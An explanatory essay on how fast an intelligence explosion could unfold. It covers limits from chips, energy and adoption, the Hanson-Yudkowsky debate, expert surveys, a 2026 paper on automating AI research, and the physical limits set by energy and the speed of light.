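**Chips.** If software improvements ran out after a thousand-fold gain, companies would still need 10,000 times as much computing power to reach a ten-million-fold increase in effective compute. Training compute has recently grown fourfold a year, and at that pace the increase would take under seven years. If computing power doubled only every two years, it would take about 27 years.

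Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider what happens if AI improves software and chip technology and also builds more chip factories. New software can spread to existing chips almost at once, while a new factory takes years to build. An intelligence explosion that depended on factories would therefore start more slowly, though it could go much further than one in software alone.

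**Energy.** Forethought estimated that solar power on Earth could raise the world's electricity supply about 3,000-fold. That would take about 270 years if the supply grew by 3% a year, but less than 12 if robots built solar panels and more robots, and the supply doubled every year. How soon such robots follow human-level AI may therefore affect the timeline more than the physical limit on energy does.

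**Adoption.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, because firms have to reorganise and laws have to change. Electric motors took a similar time to raise productivity in factories. The first factories to buy them mostly used them to turn the same shafts that steam engines had turned, and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

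Slow adoption limits what AI does in the world much more than it limits how capable AI becomes. An AI company can use its own models in research on the day it finishes them. But it needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips, so very slow adoption would eventually hold back research too.

### Hanson's case for gradual progress

In a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could start small, improve itself and quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought this would be unlike almost everything we know about innovation. Most progress comes from many small improvements, which thousands of firms make and then sell to or copy from one another. He saw intelligence as a large collection of useful tools and knowledge, so he didn't expect one clever change to make a mind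 better at everything.

He also asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. Most said 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. They answered before large language models existed, and AI has since overtaken experts on many technical tests, so the estimate now looks far too long.

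But Hanson doesn't think growth must stay slow forever. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years when they farmed and every 15 years after they built factories. The doubling time shrank by a factor of 250 in the first transition and about 67 in the second. A third transition of similar size would cut it to between about three weeks and three months.

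In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson predicted that an economy run by computer copies of human brains would double every month or so. At that pace it would grow fiftyfold in about six months and ten-million-fold in two years. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about how fast growth could become than about whether it would happen throughout the economy or inside one project. Two past transitions to faster growth are very thin evidence for a third, and an economy could grow ten-million-fold without any member being ten million times smarter than us.

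Competition among AI companies in 2026 fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, since several companies have models of similar ability. The AI Futures Project's August update reports that China's best models are about four months behind the leading American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the project suspects the real gap is larger.

But the advantage of a four-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute doubles every four months, the leader has twice as much as its rival, but if it doubled every week, the leader would have more than 100,000 times as much. So for years progress could be as widely shared as Hanson expects, and then become very unequal if it sped up, unless the others could copy new methods within days.

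### What researchers expect after human level

In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. On those figures, a wait of decades is much more likely than a wait of months. Machines that were vastly cheaper than people but no more capable also counted, so some respondents may have been thinking of a smaller change than superintelligence.

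Researchers in the 2023 survey assessed the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. According to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), 53% of them gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. A tenfold speedup is modest by the standards of the *AI 2027* forecast, but it would still mean a century of progress in ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a faster version, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years.

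Experts disagreed in a similar way at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that fully automated AI research was coming and might bring rapid acceleration. Others thought researchers were just using better software tools, as they always have.

In September 2026, 22 researchers published the GovAI paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. They think preliminary evidence suggests that automated research could cause one, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

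Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and according to the paper, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Its evidence that automation is close includes Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

That is a very fast rise, but it doesn't mean research is much faster yet. If those tasks used to take 26% of the company's research time, doing them instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

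News reports of the paper differ in emphasis. According to the Korean report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), the researchers think that within two years AI could do most AI research projects that now take people months. The Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026) adds that they consider an intelligence explosion uncertain, because limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. They still want governments to prepare, since an explosion might leave little time to react. The paper therefore warns that an explosion may be near, but it doesn't give a date for superintelligence.

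### Growth over thousands of years

Steady growth would also eventually exhaust the universe's resources. If the world economy kept doubling every 20 years, it would double 500 times in 10,000 years and become about 10¹⁵⁰ times as large. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support about 10⁷⁰ economies the size of today's. Hanson and others have used this argument to show that growth at the present rate must be a brief phase of history.

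Growth in effective compute would end even sooner. Forethought estimates that effective compute could rise by about 23 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth, and by 32 with all the Sun's output. It would reach these limits in 25 and 35 years if it doubled every four months, or in about 1,500 and 2,100 years if it doubled every 20 years. Even slow exponential growth would therefore have to end long before ten thousand years had passed, so predicting that AI will improve exponentially for that long isn't a cautious alternative to predicting an explosion.

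After that, AI could gain more energy and matter only by travelling to other stars, and nothing travels faster than light. A civilisation that spread in every direction at a constant speed would fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the time, so each doubling of the volume would take longer than the last. After 1,000 years the next doubling would take 260 years, and after 10,000 years it would take 2,600.

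Near the Sun there are about four stars for every 1,000 cubic light years of space. The time needed to reach a given number of them is at least:

| Stars within reach | Distance | At the speed of light | At a tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 light years | 14 years | 140 years |
| 10 million | 840 light years | 840 years | 8,400 years |
| The whole galaxy | about 75,000 light years | 75,000 years | 750,000 years |

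Real expansion would be slower, because the travellers would have to stop and build things. Today's spacecraft also travel far below these speeds. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, would need more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star beyond the Sun. Our galaxy is also a fairly thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach grows only with the square of the time.

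A level of intelligence that needed a star's resources could arrive within decades of human-level AI if machines could build more machines very quickly. If the energy supply grew by 3% a year instead, getting there would take most of a thousand years. If nothing can travel faster than light, a level that needed ten million stars would take at least 840 years, and one that needed the whole galaxy would take at least 75,000. Greater intelligence couldn't shorten those minimum times unless that limit turned out to be wrong.

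Those long waits might also bring little extra ability. A galaxy of 200 billion stars would add about 11 orders of magnitude to the 32 available from the Sun. If ability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, this last and by far slowest stage would add only about a third as much ability as all the growth before it. The result would hardly be a single mind, because a thought would take about 200,000 years to cross the galaxy and return.
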